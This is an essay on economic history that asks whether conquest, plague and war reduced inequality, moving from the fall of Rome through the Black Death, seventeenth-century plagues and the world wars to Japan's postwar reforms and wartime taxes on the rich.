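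Most tenants probably stayed where they were. Wooden tablets from the 490s record farmers near the desert's edge selling olive trees and small plots under Roman law, and African potteries kept exporting tableware. If a Vandal collects the rent that a senator used to collect, the share going to the richest hardly changes. The Vandals therefore replaced Africa's old owners and did them great harm, but there is little sign of leveling.

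The Vandals themselves held the land for less than a century. The eastern emperor Justinian destroyed their kingdom in 533 and 534, then allowed the heirs of dispossessed landowners to reclaim family property. They could claim only what their parents or grandparents had owned, and they had five years to do it. Geiseric had made his main seizures more than ninety years earlier, so many claims must have been too old or impossible to prove.

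### Italy from the Gothic kings to Gregory the Great

Italy's senators outlasted the western emperors by about sixty years. Odoacer, the general who deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476, and Theoderic, the Ostrogothic king who killed him and took over in 493, both needed experienced men to govern. In *Letter 4013*, the senator Cassiodorus has Theoderic write to a count of the private estates, a man of "most illustrious" rank, asking that an official traveling to Pannonia be given provisions "according to ancient custom". Salzman (2021), in *Approaches to the Fate of the Late Antique City*, finds that senators reinvested in Rome after each of its crises, while the influence of its bishops grew slowly.

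These senators were already poorer than their grandparents, because they no longer collected rent from most of their land outside Italy and Sicily. Rome was also shrinking. Kemp estimates that its population fell by about 97 percent, from around 1 million to around 30,000, and attributes much of the decline to people moving away once the free grain stopped. Much of that grain had come from Africa.

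Justinian's attempt to recover Italy did far more damage than the fall of the emperors had. His army invaded in 535, the fighting lasted nearly twenty years, and Rome changed hands several times. Procopius, a historian who had served on the invading general's staff, describes nobles begging for bread after the Goths captured the city in 546. One of them was Rusticiana, the widow of the philosopher Boethius. He also reports that the Goths, near defeat, killed 300 child hostages from leading families. Plague reached Italy during the war, and the Lombards invaded in 568. In the 590s Pope Gregory wrote of Rome that "outside we are stabbed without cease by hostile swords", and that mutinous soldiers inside were a greater danger.

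Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* uses Gregory's letters to describe aristocrats living on papal charity. A former governor of Samnium, a region of southern Italy, received four solidi and some wine. Widows and orphans from families that had long held high office received similarly small gifts. The yearly cash income that Olympiodorus gives for a great house is 72,000 times the former governor's four solidi.

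That comparison makes the fall look a little simpler than it was, because a provincial governor may not have come from a great family. Some people on the pope's lists were also not fallen nobles. Roman Letters' *Gregory the Great (Wisigothic)* summarizes a letter of about 590 in which the pope orders stipends for "handmaids of God" (nuns). He also sent his aunt Pateria 400 measures of wheat and forty solidi to buy shoes for her servants. Someone with servants was hardly destitute, though she evidently could no longer count on her own estates to clothe them.

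The Church could afford this because it had become a great landlord. In the same letter about Rome's troubles, Gregory mentions that he has sent a subdeacon, Peter, to manage Church property in Sicily. The University of Pennsylvania's *From Constantine's Rome to the Leonine City* notes that the popes also took on work for which the Byzantine government lacked staff, including much of the city's poor relief. So the bishop of Rome now lived partly on rents from overseas and used them to support dependents in the city, as senators once had. Some of the land had come from the nobles. Gregory was born into a wealthy Roman family, served as city prefect, and then gave his inheritance to found monasteries.

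The harm to Italy's senators and their replacement are both well documented. Lombard dukes, Byzantine officers and the Church took over most of what the senators had controlled. Some nobles escaped to Constantinople. Others of lower rank seem to have survived at home, since Pope Gregory addressed a letter to the "clergy, nobles, gentry, and commonalty" of Naples. The Senate last appears as a working body in 603, and about 630 a pope turned its meeting hall into a church. Leveling is likely, because the largest fortunes had vanished and none of that size replaced them, but no one has the records to measure it.

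### Gaul

Senatorial families did best in southern Gaul. Sidonius Apollinaris, a landowner from Lyon, married an emperor's daughter and became prefect of Rome in 468. About two years later he became bishop of Clermont and organized resistance to the Visigoths, another Germanic people with a kingdom in the region. When the emperor handed the city over to them in 475, the Visigothic king exiled Sidonius, then let him return as bishop. In 507 Sidonius's son led men from Clermont into battle for the Visigoths, and he later became a bishop too.

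A bishopric was a good refuge for a senatorial family. It came with land and servants, lasted for life, and made the holder the most powerful man in his town as secular officials disappeared. Kings needed bishops, who could read, keep accounts and calm a crowd. According to ACOUP, the new western kingdoms were much weaker than the empire and urban life was ruined, but the Church survived and even thrived. Families also passed bishoprics on, often from uncle to nephew. Gregory of Tours, a bishop and historian of the late sixth century, boasted that all but five of his predecessors at Tours had been his relatives.

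The evidence is biased because bishops wrote the history, and families that produced no bishops mostly drop out of it. But the pattern fits the idea that regional landowners were less exposed than the great houses of Rome. They lost any property abroad and the chance of office in Italy, but they kept their local farms and their rank, and new kings had reason to bargain with them. The landowners of southern Gaul therefore suffered moderate harm, with little replacement for several generations and no clear leveling.

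In northern Gaul, Frankish kings and their followers took over a larger part of the land, and by the seventh century the region again had very rich nobles. Historians cannot tell how many of these nobles had Roman ancestors, because Roman families had begun giving their children Frankish names.

### What bones and belongings show

Kemp notes that people in Italy had been growing taller before Rome's rise and argues that ordinary imperial subjects ended up 8 cm shorter than they would have been had the trend continued. Wismayer repeats the figure for the end of the western empire and adds that people around the Mediterranean began to grow taller again only after Rome's decline.

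The 8 cm is the difference between a measured height and a projected one, so people need not have become shorter. If heights had been rising by 1 cm a century and then stopped, after eight centuries they would be 8 cm below the projection, even though people were as tall as before. The size of the gap depends on how long the earlier growth could have lasted, and it could not have continued indefinitely.

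Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019) offer a better test in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*. They collected more than 35,000 bone measurements from over 10,000 adults born between 500 BC and AD 750. Most skeletons are incomplete, and the usual formulas for estimating height from one bone assume modern body proportions, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that extracts what the lengths of several bones have in common. This produced a single score for body size in each half century. The scores have no units, so they can't be used to check a figure of 8 cm.

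Body size was falling by the second century BC, reached its lowest point between AD 50 and 100, recovered slowly, and then rose much faster from the fifth century. The broad pattern supports Kemp, but the turning points don't match the dates of the western empire very well. The decline began under the Republic, and the recovery began some three centuries before the last emperor. In Britain the scores rose steadily from about 350 to 550, so the improvement was under way sixty years before Roman rule ended there.

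Most other evidence on living standards points the other way. Jongman and colleagues report that family incomes in Egypt rose from about twice subsistence to about four times between the early first century and the 160s, when a plague struck. People across the empire ate more meat, fruit and vegetables as the population grew, and less as it fell. At Nettuno, south of Rome, the amount of fine tableware and storage jars per person rose and fell in the same pattern. Farm animals were also larger under Rome than before or after, so they became smaller as the empire declined, even though people grew taller.

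Jongman and colleagues think disease most likely explains how people could eat better and still be shorter. A child fighting malaria or intestinal worms has less energy for growth, and Rome's crowded cities, busy ports and public baths spread infections. Many houses also had the toilet in the kitchen. On this view, people grew taller later partly because the cities had emptied. Whether landlords were also taking less from them is a separate question.

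The sample may also overrepresent poor people in the early period, because many Romans cremated their dead between the third century BC and the early or middle first century AD, perhaps the rich more than the poor. This would exaggerate the early decline. Jongman and colleagues accept that it may explain some of the trend but doubt that it explains all of it. Migration from the north could also have raised the average, but the pattern is similar in nearly every region, which makes this less likely. The exception is the East, mostly modern Israel, where body size stayed low or fell in late antiquity. The eastern empire had not collapsed, so this fits Kemp's argument, but there are few skeletons from the region.

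Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* argues that people's health suffered badly under Rome, whatever they owned. That is a fair reading of the bones, but it is only very indirect evidence about leveling. The excavation reports seldom record the rank of the dead, so the series cannot show whether nobles and peasants became closer in height.

### Ward-Perkins and Wickham

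Historians disagree about what the loss of Roman goods meant for the people who had used them. The Oxford archaeologist and historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in a 2005 book that the end of the western empire was a disaster for ordinary people. Energy Skeptic's *Ward-Perkins “The Fall of Rome”* quotes passages in which he calls the fifth century "a time of real crisis" and rejects the idea of a peaceful adjustment. His main evidence is everyday objects. Under Rome, even modest farmhouses had tiled roofs and well-made pots from distant workshops. Afterwards these became rare in much of the West, and potters in Britain stopped using the wheel.

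Chris Wickham, a medieval historian also at Oxford, accepts that production became simpler but attributes this to a fall in demand. He argues that large workshops and long trade routes depended mainly on demand from the state and rich landowners, which shrank when the tax system failed and aristocrats became poorer. The weakness of the state and the aristocracy also left many peasants freer, with lower rents or none and more control over what they grew. Coarse pottery could therefore be a sign that landlords were taking less.

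Regional differences partly support Wickham's link between rich landowners and complex production. In northern Gaul nobles remained wealthy and large potteries survived, while in Britain both disappeared. But he cannot easily explain the good pots in small farmhouses. Their owners had valued them enough to buy them, and a family that had always bought its pots could not suddenly start making equally good ones. Both historians can be right about the same household, which might have paid less rent and eaten more while living under a leaking thatched roof. Neither account fits well with the idea that peasants gained everything the senators lost. Much of the old wealth had depended on trade and security that no longer existed, so it was lost rather than transferred to anyone else.

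In *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region*, Milanovic (2019) concludes that income inequality across the region was probably lower around 700 than under Augustus, though he acknowledges an opposing view that it rose as the western empire dissolved. In an essay described in *The decline and fall of the Roman empire was a spur…to progress*, Scheidel argues that Rome's fall brought down a plutocratic ruling class and freed working people from exploitation. Both conclusions are plausible for Britain and for Italy after Justinian's wars, but much less so for Vandal Africa or southern Gaul. Even where peasants gained independence, Wickham finds that kings, nobles and churches had taken much of it back by about 1000.

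## The Black Death and the later plagues that did not level

The Black Death reached Western Europe in late 1347, long after landlords there had recovered their hold over the peasants. It was a pandemic of plague, an infection with the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, and by 1352 it had killed about half the people of Europe and the Mediterranean. Fields, houses and governments survived, but the share of wealth held by the rich fell steeply in most places where historians can measure it. In the seventeenth century, plague killed 30 to 40 percent of the people in much of Italy, but the rich kept almost all they had, a difference that the number of deaths cannot explain.

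In this section "the elite" means the richest tenth of property-owning households or, in England, the nobles and gentry who lived on rents.

### What the Italian tax registers record

Most of the evidence comes from Guido Alfani, an economic historian at Bocconi University in Milan, and his colleagues. Many Italian towns and villages owed tax as a community and divided it among households according to the property each owned. Officials recorded the value of each household's property in a register called the *estimo*. Alfani (2014), in *Economic inequality in northwestern Italy*, explains that most of these registers cover only land and buildings, and that officials renewed them every few decades under rules that hardly changed for centuries. Historians can use the entries to rank households and calculate a Gini coefficient or the share of property held by the top tenth.

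*Long-term trends in economic inequality* (Alfani and Ammannati, 2017) covers 14 communities in Tuscany, five of which have registers from before the plague. In Prato, the richest tenth owned 65.7 percent of taxable wealth in 1325 and 48.1 percent in 1372.

The fall was even larger immediately after the plague. Alfani's *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times* reports that Prato's Gini fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356. In the village of Santa Maria Impruneta, it fell from 0.556 in 1330 to 0.357 in 1350. Inequality also fell steeply in ten other villages around Florence. In southern France, Toulouse's Gini dropped from 0.752 to 0.606 between 1335 and 1398, while Albi's barely moved. Inequality also stayed flat at Antella, a Tuscan village where the number of households fell by only 15 percent, compared with about 34 percent at Santa Maria Impruneta.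 One village proves little, but we would expect this difference if the deaths caused the leveling.

Alfani (2017), in *The top rich in Europe in the long run of history*, estimates that the richest tenth lost 15 to 20 percentage points of all wealth across the regions as a whole. Before the plague they had held about 64 percent, the same share as in Europe in 2010, and they regained it only in the second half of the 1600s. Before 1600, however, this average covers only the Florentine state and the lands of the House of Savoy in the northwest, and some places recovered much sooner. Prato's Gini had reached 0.743 by 1402, higher than before the plague, though it later settled lower. In the northwest, inequality kept falling until about 1450.

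The registers leave out people at both ends of society. In 1372, 37.6 percent of Prato's households had no taxable property, and the published Ginis exclude them. If *p* is the propertyless share of households and *G* is the Gini among owners, the Gini for everyone is

G(all) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *G*

For Prato in 1372, *G* was 0.591, so the figure including propertyless households is 0.376 + 0.624 × 0.591, or 0.745. Nobody knows what share of households was propertyless before the plague. If it was more than about 14 percent, inequality fell between 1325 and 1372 even with those households included. A share that high seems likely, because later counts range from 18 to 38 percent.

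The registers are incomplete for the richest owners. They usually omit church land, and the 14 communities do not include the city of Florence, whose citizens were the richest people in Tuscany. The village registers also leave out land that Florentines owned in the countryside, so if Florentines bought fields from the survivors, the registers would show only what the villagers still had. The Tuscan figures therefore measure leveling among townspeople and villagers much better than among the great banking families.

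The historian David Herlihy had earlier concluded that wealth in Tuscany became more concentrated after the plague. Alfani and Ammannati found that he reached a different result from theirs because he had compared early registers that left out the poor with a Florentine survey of 1427 that counted nearly everyone. At Santa Maria Impruneta, adding the propertyless raises the 1427 Gini from 0.540 to 0.660, enough to make a fall in inequality look like a rise.

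### Scarce workers and cheap land

Employers had to compete for the workers who survived. In southern England a building laborer earned about 1½ pence a day in the 1340s, 3 pence by the 1370s and 4 pence after about 1412. A skilled craftsman's pay rose from 3 pence to 5 and then 6, so it fell from about twice a laborer's pay to about one and a half times. Grain stayed expensive until the mid-1370s, so much of the early gain went on food.

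Landlords adjusted slowly too. The economic historian John Munro points out that English lords began leasing out their home farms on a large scale only in the 1380s, some thirty years after the plague. One explanation is that England had been so overcrowded that the first epidemic mostly removed surplus labor. Some historians of Germany likewise think that workers became scarce only after a third wave of plague in the 1370s.

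Wages also rose outside Europe. Alfani reports that they jumped in Cairo after 1348 and rose over a longer period after the plague of Justinian's reign. By his figures, the daily pay of unskilled workers in Egyptian towns bought two and a half times as much wheat in 720 as in 400.

A simple model shows why. Suppose output *Y* depends on land *R*, labor *L* and the state of technology *A*:

Y = A × R^α × L^β, with α + β = 1

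Here α is land's share of income and β is labor's. If rents and wages reflect what an extra acre or an extra worker adds to output, their ratio is

r/w = (α/β) × (L/R)

Plague halves *L* and leaves *R* alone, so the ratio halves. If land's share is 40 percent, wages rise by 32 percent and the rent of an acre falls by 34 percent. (The formula also fixes how easily land can stand in for workers, an assumption that matters far more once machines can replace them.)

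But falling rents do not guarantee leveling. In this model landowners as a group still receive 40 percent of all income. If half of them die too and the survivors inherit their land, each owns twice as much at about two thirds of the old rent per acre, and earns 32 percent more, as each surviving worker does. The gap narrows only if a smaller share of owners than of workers dies, so that more people share the reduced rents, or if workers acquire land.

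Many workers did acquire land. Higher pay let them save, and much property was for sale because survivors had inherited fields they could not farm and hired hands were expensive. In parts of northern and central Germany, villages doubled or tripled the land they held.

Inheritance law added to the supply of land for sale. Much of Europe practiced partible inheritance, in which heirs divided an estate equally. A man with 90 hectares and three sons left each of them 30. Alfani argues that this did much to break up the great estates. But if plague killed two of the sons, the third inherited all 90 hectares, and Herlihy had expected such survivors to grow rich. Division probably reduced inequality most where heirs then sold their land.

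The Black Death did not reduce inequality everywhere. Spain had few people and plenty of land before the plague, so the deaths disrupted trade without relieving a land shortage, and income inequality rose for about four decades. In Rostock, a German port on the Baltic, inequality was rising by 1378, probably because booming trade drew in poor migrants. In England, the share of households too poor for a respectable standard of living fell from 41 percent in 1290 to 22 percent in 1381. Yet by one estimate the income Gini was 0.33 in both years, and inequality fell only if a different estimate for 1290, 0.367, is used.

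### Whether the rich died less often

English records allow a rough comparison by rank. Brewminate's *The economic impact of the Black Death* reports a death rate of 23.6 percent among aristocrats who held land directly from the king, and national estimates as high as over 60 percent. *The Black Death and Clerical Prospects in England* (2023) puts deaths among the 9,000 to 10,000 priests with permanent parish posts at 40 to 50 percent. For peasants, historians rely on manor records of holdings passing to new tenants, which usually suggest that 40 to 60 percent died.

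On these figures, the great landholders died about half as often as their tenants. The groups differ in age, and the aristocrats were few, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, nobles ate better, could move to another manor and lived in solid houses with fewer rats, while priests had to visit the dying. *The Paleodemography of the Black Death 1347-1351* (DeWitte 2006) compared skeletons from a plague cemetery with those from an earlier one and found that people already in poor health were more likely to die, though the difference was smaller than in normal times. This is evidence against the old belief that the plague killed at random.

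Plague later became more clearly a disease of the poor, but wealth protected people unevenly. In 1630 nearly 20 percent of the members of Venice's Great Council died, while the republic as a whole lost about 40 percent of its people. In Genoa in 1656–57, plague killed 40 percent of governing council members.

In 1348, death and loss of wealth often fell on different people. Dead lords' estates passed intact to their heirs, who became poorer over the following decades as rents fell and wages rose. Scheidel, quoted by Alfani, says that English landlords' income from land fell by 20 to 30 percent in the first half of the fifteenth century. Many gentry slipped down the social scale, while the great lords kept their position despite lower incomes.

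Scheidel adds that three quarters of English noble families had no heirs left after two generations. Noble lines often died out in ordinary times, and their land commonly passed through daughters to other nobles, so plague was only part of the cause. Alfani and Ammannati cite evidence that a wave of new families entered the elite in Florence. Nobles and merchants remained the elite even as new families replaced old ones.

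### Labor laws and serfdom

English employers quickly turned to the law. In June 1349 Edward III's government issued the Ordinance of Labourers, which required able-bodied people under sixty without their own land or trade to accept any work offered, at the wages usual in 1346. In 1351 Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers, which set maximum daily wages, such as a penny for haymaking and three pence for a master carpenter. Royal justices fined thousands of workers who took more.

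The laws may have slowed the rise in wages, but within a generation laborers were earning twice the old rate. Landlords as a group wanted low wages, but each needed workers for his own harvest. A lord could take his neighbor's workers by paying a little extra, perhaps disguised as meals or a free plot, and a peasant who disliked his terms could leave for another manor. Resentment of the laws also contributed to the great revolt of 1381. The rules on dress had loosened by then too. A law of 1363 let all but the lowest laborers wear fur and reserved only the better furs for their superiors. Italian cities passed similar decrees "against the laborers", which Alfani says soon became untenable.

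The shortage of workers that freed many peasants in the west gave lords east of the river Elbe a reason to force theirs to stay, and they succeeded. *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Germany ca. 1300 1850* (2019) explains that princes there were deep in debt and gave their nobles abandoned land, courts and police powers in return for money. Lords could then forbid peasants to leave, and demand higher dues and more unpaid work. Historians call the result the "second serfdom", which developed over generations and varied a good deal within the region.

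Egypt's rulers, the Mamluks, were a military caste who drew their income from villages they held only on temporary grants. The historian Stuart Borsch argues that they acted together to keep squeezing the surviving peasants, that the peasants fled, and that the irrigation system decayed for lack of labor. The rise in Cairo's wages is hard to reconcile with the bleakest version of this account, although townspeople may have gained while villagers suffered. Spanish rulers in Mexico had more success in holding down wages. Epidemics killed perhaps 80 percent of the population in some areas, yet real wages stayed flat throughout the sixteenth century, probably because the Spaniards relied on forced labor. Wages rose only after the labor market became freer in the early 1600s.

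A shortage of workers makes each of them more valuable, which gives workers more bargaining power but also gives landlords more reason to coerce them. The outcome seems to have depended on whether landlords could stop workers from leaving and stop each other from competing to hire them.

### The plagues of 1629–30 and 1656–57

Plague kept returning to Europe, and two of the worst later epidemics struck Italy. In 1629–30, plague killed 30 to 35 percent of people in the north. Another epidemic hit the center and south in 1656–57 and killed 30 to 43 percent of the Kingdom of Naples' population.

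Alfani compared wealth inequality in northern Italian cities around 1600 and 1650. Plague killed about 59 percent of people in Padua and 61 percent in Verona, but inequality did not fall in either city. In Bergamo, which lost 38 percent, the Gini coefficient fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.715, but had reached 0.764 by 1700. Cherasco escaped the plague, and its inequality trend looks much like the others'.

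Registers compiled decades apart could miss a brief fall in inequality, and evidence from the city of Ivrea suggests that they did. Ivrea's records allow a yearly series, in which inequality fell during the 1630 epidemic but by 1632 was higher than before the plague. The leveling lasted about two years, compared with decades after 1348.

One reason was a change in inheritance. Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, describes the spread of the *fideicommissum*, or entail, which obliged each generation to pass on the bulk of the family property undivided. Tuscan families had rarely used it before the Black Death, but by the late fifteenth century it was common. Heirs could not split an entailed estate or put large amounts of its land on the market, so entails helped protect the fortunes of the rich when plague killed many people at once.

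Entail cannot be the whole explanation, because inequality in Tuscany began to rise again in the 1370s, long before entail became common. It also cannot explain why real wages did not rise in Milan after plague killed 46 percent of the people in 1630, or in Rome after the plague of 1656–57.

Alfani argues that wages stayed flat because the epidemic reduced the demand for workers as well as the supply. It killed skilled craftsmen and the merchants who organized production, which left less work for unskilled people. Northern Europe had suffered much less, and Dutch competitors were taking over Italy's markets. Many Italian merchants moved their money from workshops into land, which concentrated landownership further. Alfani admits that much of this reconstruction is hypothetical, but it fits the flat wages better than an explanation based on inheritance does.

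A plague can make a society statistically more equal by killing its poorest members. This may explain why the share of households without property in the Republic of Venice fell from 3.9 percent in 1600 to 2.3 percent in 1650. Wages were flat and large estates remained intact, so few of the poor can have escaped poverty, and Alfani suspects that many had died. The poor lived in crowded houses, and city authorities, who blamed them for spreading infection, expelled beggars or shut them in places where plague spread easily. A friar who helped fight the epidemic in Genoa saw God's providence in it, because otherwise there would be too many people to feed.

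### Plague and war in Germany

Germany suffered a similar plague in 1627–29, during the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). VoxEU reports that war and plague together killed 40 percent of the population. Inequality did fall in Germany, and it stayed down. The Gini was just under 0.68 around 1600, about 0.62 in 1650 and 0.59 in 1700, by which time the Italian average was 0.80.

| Place | Gini before | Gini after |
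|---|---|---|
| Augsburg | 0.843 (1604) | 0.751 (1660) |
| Schwäbisch Hall | 0.757 (1618) | 0.607 (1652) |
| Erfurt | 0.785 (1620) | 0.731 (1661) |
| Wildberg (small rural town) | 0.758 (1614) | 0.625 (1643) |
| Bergamo, Italy (plague without war) | 0.723 (1610) | 0.715 (1640) |

*Economic inequality in preindustrial Germany, ca. 1300–1850* (Alfani, Gierok and Schaff, 2022) compares Germany with the Savoy lands, which had a similar plague but little fighting, to separate the effects of plague and war. It attributes most of the fall in German inequality to the war. Armies burned buildings and ruined trade, and in some towns Catholics and Protestants seized property from each other's wealthy supporters. After the war, land was cheap, labor was scarce, wages rose, and small landholders gained most.

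Entail offers little defense against any of this. It keeps an estate in one piece, but the owner still loses his income if soldiers burn the barns and the tenants flee. The German case fits the idea that Italian families had protected their wealth from the effects of deaths in the family, but not from physical destruction. But it is only a partial test, because wages also rose in Germany and not in Italy. A better test would compare Italian towns where entail was common with those where it was rare.

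Schaff (2020) studied 687 conflicts and 72 German localities over four centuries and found that most fighting made wealth more unequal. Rulers paid for it with taxes that fell most heavily on the poor. Only the Thirty Years' War destroyed enough to outweigh this effect.

### From the Spanish flu to Covid-19

Modern pandemics have killed far smaller shares of the population than the Black Death did. The Spanish flu of 1918–19 killed at least 50 million people by the usual estimates, about as many as the Black Death killed in Europe and the Mediterranean, but out of a much larger world population. Alfani (2021), in *Pandemics & Inequality*, concludes that the flu probably increased inequality, citing evidence from Italy that the poor suffered most from the loss of work.

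Covid-19 killed roughly 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths. That is about 0.2 percent of humanity, and most of the dead were past working age, so the deaths themselves did not make labor scarce. Share prices fell by about a third in early 2020, then recovered within months as governments and central banks stepped in. The World Inequality Lab found that billionaires' share of the world's wealth rose more in 2020 than in any earlier year on record.

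In the United States, the richest 1 percent held roughly 30 percent of household wealth before the Covid-19 pandemic and one or two percentage points more by the end of 2021, according to Federal Reserve estimates. The poorest half's share also rose, from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, helped by relief payments and rising house prices. The share held by the households in between shrank.

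## The two world wars and the fortunes of the rich

Alfani finds only two periods in the past seven centuries when Europe's rich lost a large part of their share of wealth. One followed the Black Death, and the other ran from 1915 to 1945, according to a passage quoted in DeLong (2017), *Must-Read*. Their share also fell in Germany in the seventeenth century, but that fall was regional. In the two world wars, governments called up more men than ever before, and they taxed and controlled their economies heavily to supply them. The rich lost much of their income and property, even in countries that won.

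In this section, "the elite" means the richest 1 percent by income or wealth, except in the discussion of war deaths, where it means British peers and graduates. Economists calculate the shares below from tax and estate records. All figures except the Japanese ones are rounded, and estimates of wealth shares differ by several percentage points.

| Country | Income, 1912–18 | Income, 1937–40 | Income, 1945–49 | Wealth, about 1910 | Wealth, about 1950 |
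|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18% | 14% | 7.5% | 55–60% | 30–35% |
| Britain | 19% | 17% | 11.5% | 65–70% | about 45% |
| United States | 18% | 16% | 11% | about 45% | about 30% |
| Japan | 14–20%* | 20% | 6.4% | no series | no series |
| Sweden (neutral) | 21% | 12% | 10% | 55–60% | 30–35% |

*Range for 1886–1938.

Sweden fought in neither war, yet its richest 1 percent ended up with about the same share of wealth as France's. The timing differed, because Sweden's top income share had already fallen a long way before 1939. Moriguchi and Saez (2010), in *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005*, note that the Second World War affected top incomes much less in Sweden and Switzerland than in the countries that fought. Roine and Waldenström (2010) found that Sweden fitted neither the pattern of the English-speaking countries nor the continental one.

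Iacono reports in *Book Review* that in most of the countries Scheidel examined, top income shares fell much more during the wars than in the decades after them. Shares then stayed low for longer in some countries than in others. In the 1960s the richest 0.1 percent received about 2 percent of income in France, Japan and the United States. By the early 2000s their share had returned to its level before the Second World War in the United States but was still low in France and Japan.

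### How the rich lost their money

Before 1914 many wealthy Parisians lived on what they had inherited. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, in *Inherited vs self-made wealth*, define rentiers as people who consumed more than they earned by working. Between 1872 and 1927, rentiers made up about 10 percent of Parisians and owned 70 percent of the wealth.

Physical destruction accounts for only a minority of the losses of the rich. The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that it cost France nearly one year of national income over the two wars, a fifth to a quarter of the total fall in French wealth relative to income. German bombing cost Britain less than a tenth of a year's income, but British wealth fell by about four years' income, as much as in France.

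Much of the rest had been abroad. In 1913 British investors owned foreign assets worth nearly two years of national income, and French investors owned more than one year's worth. The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's bonds, many of which belonged to French savers. Governments also needed dollars to buy food and weapons, so they pressed or forced their citizens to give up foreign securities. France was still requisitioning them in 1946 and 1947.

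Inflation ruined people who had lent money. French prices rose roughly a hundredfold between 1913 and 1950, so a family that held 100,000 francs of government bonds throughout could buy only what 1,000 francs had bought in 1913. Rents and profits normally rise with prices, which protects owners of houses and shares, but governments froze rents and capped dividends, and this lowered the market value of buildings and companies. Piketty estimates that low house and share prices account for a quarter to a third of the fall in wealth relative to income.

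Taxes took a growing part of the income the rich still had. The table gives shares of income before tax, so a higher tax rate reduces them only indirectly and slowly, by leaving the rich less to save and reinvest.

Brassac (2026) shows that such losses can affect income inequality and wealth inequality very differently. In France during the Second World War, household wealth collapsed relative to national income and the top 1 percent's income share almost halved, but wealth inequality only continued the gradual decline that had begun in the First World War. In Paris, wealth inequality barely changed between 1937 and 1947, as both wealthy Parisians and those with modest savings became poorer.

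Some people also got rich from the war. France introduced a levy on wealth and wartime gains in 1945. In *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment*, Brassac (2026) finds that taxing war profiteers was much harder than the public had hoped.

### Japan from 1938 to 1952

The rich lost the most in Japan. The top 1 percent received 20 percent of all income in 1938 and 6.4 percent in 1945. The richest among them lost proportionally more. The share of the top 0.1 percent fell from 9.2 to 1.9 percent, and that of the top 0.01 percent from 3.8 to 0.6 percent. The 4 percent of people just below the top 1 percent kept roughly the same share.

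Moriguchi and Saez describe Japan's pre-war rich as landlords, shareholders and company executives. About half the income of the top 1 percent came from rents, interest and dividends. Wealthy families controlled conglomerates called *zaibatsu*, such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi. At the ten largest *zaibatsu* firms, the ten biggest shareholders held as much as 66 percent of the stock. At five leading electric power companies, an executive's bonus was 28 times the average Japanese income. Old nobles made up only 2.2 percent of the 5,000 people who paid the most income tax in 1936.

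The military government began to limit the incomes of all three groups with the National General Mobilization Act of 1938. It wanted to direct money and food to the war, and leveling was largely a side effect. Shareholders had typically received more than 10 yen a year on every 100 yen of equity, but they could receive at most 8 in 1940 and 5 by 1945. Officials limited executive bonuses and standardized wages across firms. They controlled farm rents and, from 1941, bought rice at a higher price from tenants than from landlords to encourage the people who grew it. The government also raised income taxes six times between 1937 and 1945.

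Controls and taxes had already caused most of the fall in Japan's top income share before the heavy American air raids of February to August 1945. By then the share had been falling for seven years. The bombing destroyed 51 percent of the built-up area of Tokyo and 26 percent of that of Osaka. It must have hit the rich hard, since 70 percent of the 5,000 top taxpayers lived in those two cities.

After Japan surrendered, the American-led occupation went after property. Three measures mattered most:

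- **Land reform (1947–50).** The government made landlords sell farmland to their tenants. Tenants had worked 46 percent of the land in 1941 and worked 9 percent in 1955.
- **A property tax (1946–51).** In its first year it fell on about 13 percent of households and took a third of their property on average. The richest 5,000 households lost more than 70 percent.
- **The break-up of the *zaibatsu* (1946–48).** The authorities expelled directors, confiscated their shares and sold them to employees and other investors.

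Prices rose 54-fold between 1944 and 1948, so the money landlords received was worth only a small fraction of their land. The same inflation wiped out the value of bonds and bank deposits.

These reforms had almost no effect on the top income share, which had already reached its low point, but they did reduce the largest fortunes. Moriguchi and Saez trace this through tax returns on the estates of people who died. Between 1936 and 1949, the average estate in the top 0.01 percent shrank by a factor of 140 after adjusting for inflation, while estates in the lower half of the top 1 percent shrank by a factor of 18. The figures before 1958 are imprecise because the tax office recorded estates by the year it processed them, not the year of death, but this could hardly account for such a large fall.

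Income missing from tax returns does not account for the whole fall in the income share of Japan's top 1 percent. Most interest and dividends disappeared from income tax returns after the war because the government taxed them separately. Moriguchi and Saez tested the worst case by assigning all of this income to the top 1 percent. That raised the group's share in 1999 from 7.8 to 10.6 percent, still well below the pre-war figure of about 16 percent.

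Salaried managers took over from the owners. In 1935 the ten biggest shareholders at each of twenty leading manufacturers held 23 percent of the board seats, and after 1947 they held none. By the end of the 1960s large firms chose all their executives from their own employees. Several of the old groups re-formed under their old names, but companies and banks now owned one another's shares, and the founding families did not regain control. High taxes on incomes and estates made it hard to build fortunes as large as the old ones. In 2005 the largest estates were still smaller in real terms than in 1936, although output per person had grown tenfold. Tax statistics do not name families, so they cannot show how many heirs of the old elite became managers themselves.

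### Conscription and the case for taxing the rich

Many governments taxed the rich to pay for the wars, though they could have relied mostly on taxing everyone, or on borrowing from the rich and repaying them with interest. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have tried to explain this choice.

*Taxing the rich by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage*, an extract from their book, argues that voters support high taxes on the rich when the state has treated the rich better than other citizens. In 1914–18 the state forced young men to risk their lives, while factory owners kept their factories and profited from military orders. A heavy tax on high incomes could make up for some of that difference. The extract quotes a group of American economists who told Congress in 1917 that if it was right to conscript men, "conscription of income is the more so". Small-town newspapers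 across the United States took up the phrase "conscription of wealth".

Scheve and Stasavage (2015) tested the idea in *Taxing the Rich* by collecting the top income tax rates of 20 countries from 1800 to 2013 and comparing countries that mobilized mass armies with those that did not. A similar study by Juliana Londoño Vélez counts a war as mass mobilization if more than 2 percent of the population served (Marginal Revolution, *Does war drive progressive income taxation?*, 2015). According to Scheve, no country had taxed high incomes at more than 10 percent before 1914 (Stanford University, *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*). The top rate in the United States rose from 7 to 77 percent during the First World War, and France's rose from 2 percent in 1915 to 50 percent in 1919. Neutral countries and those with smaller armies raised their top rates less,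 Michigan Radio reports.

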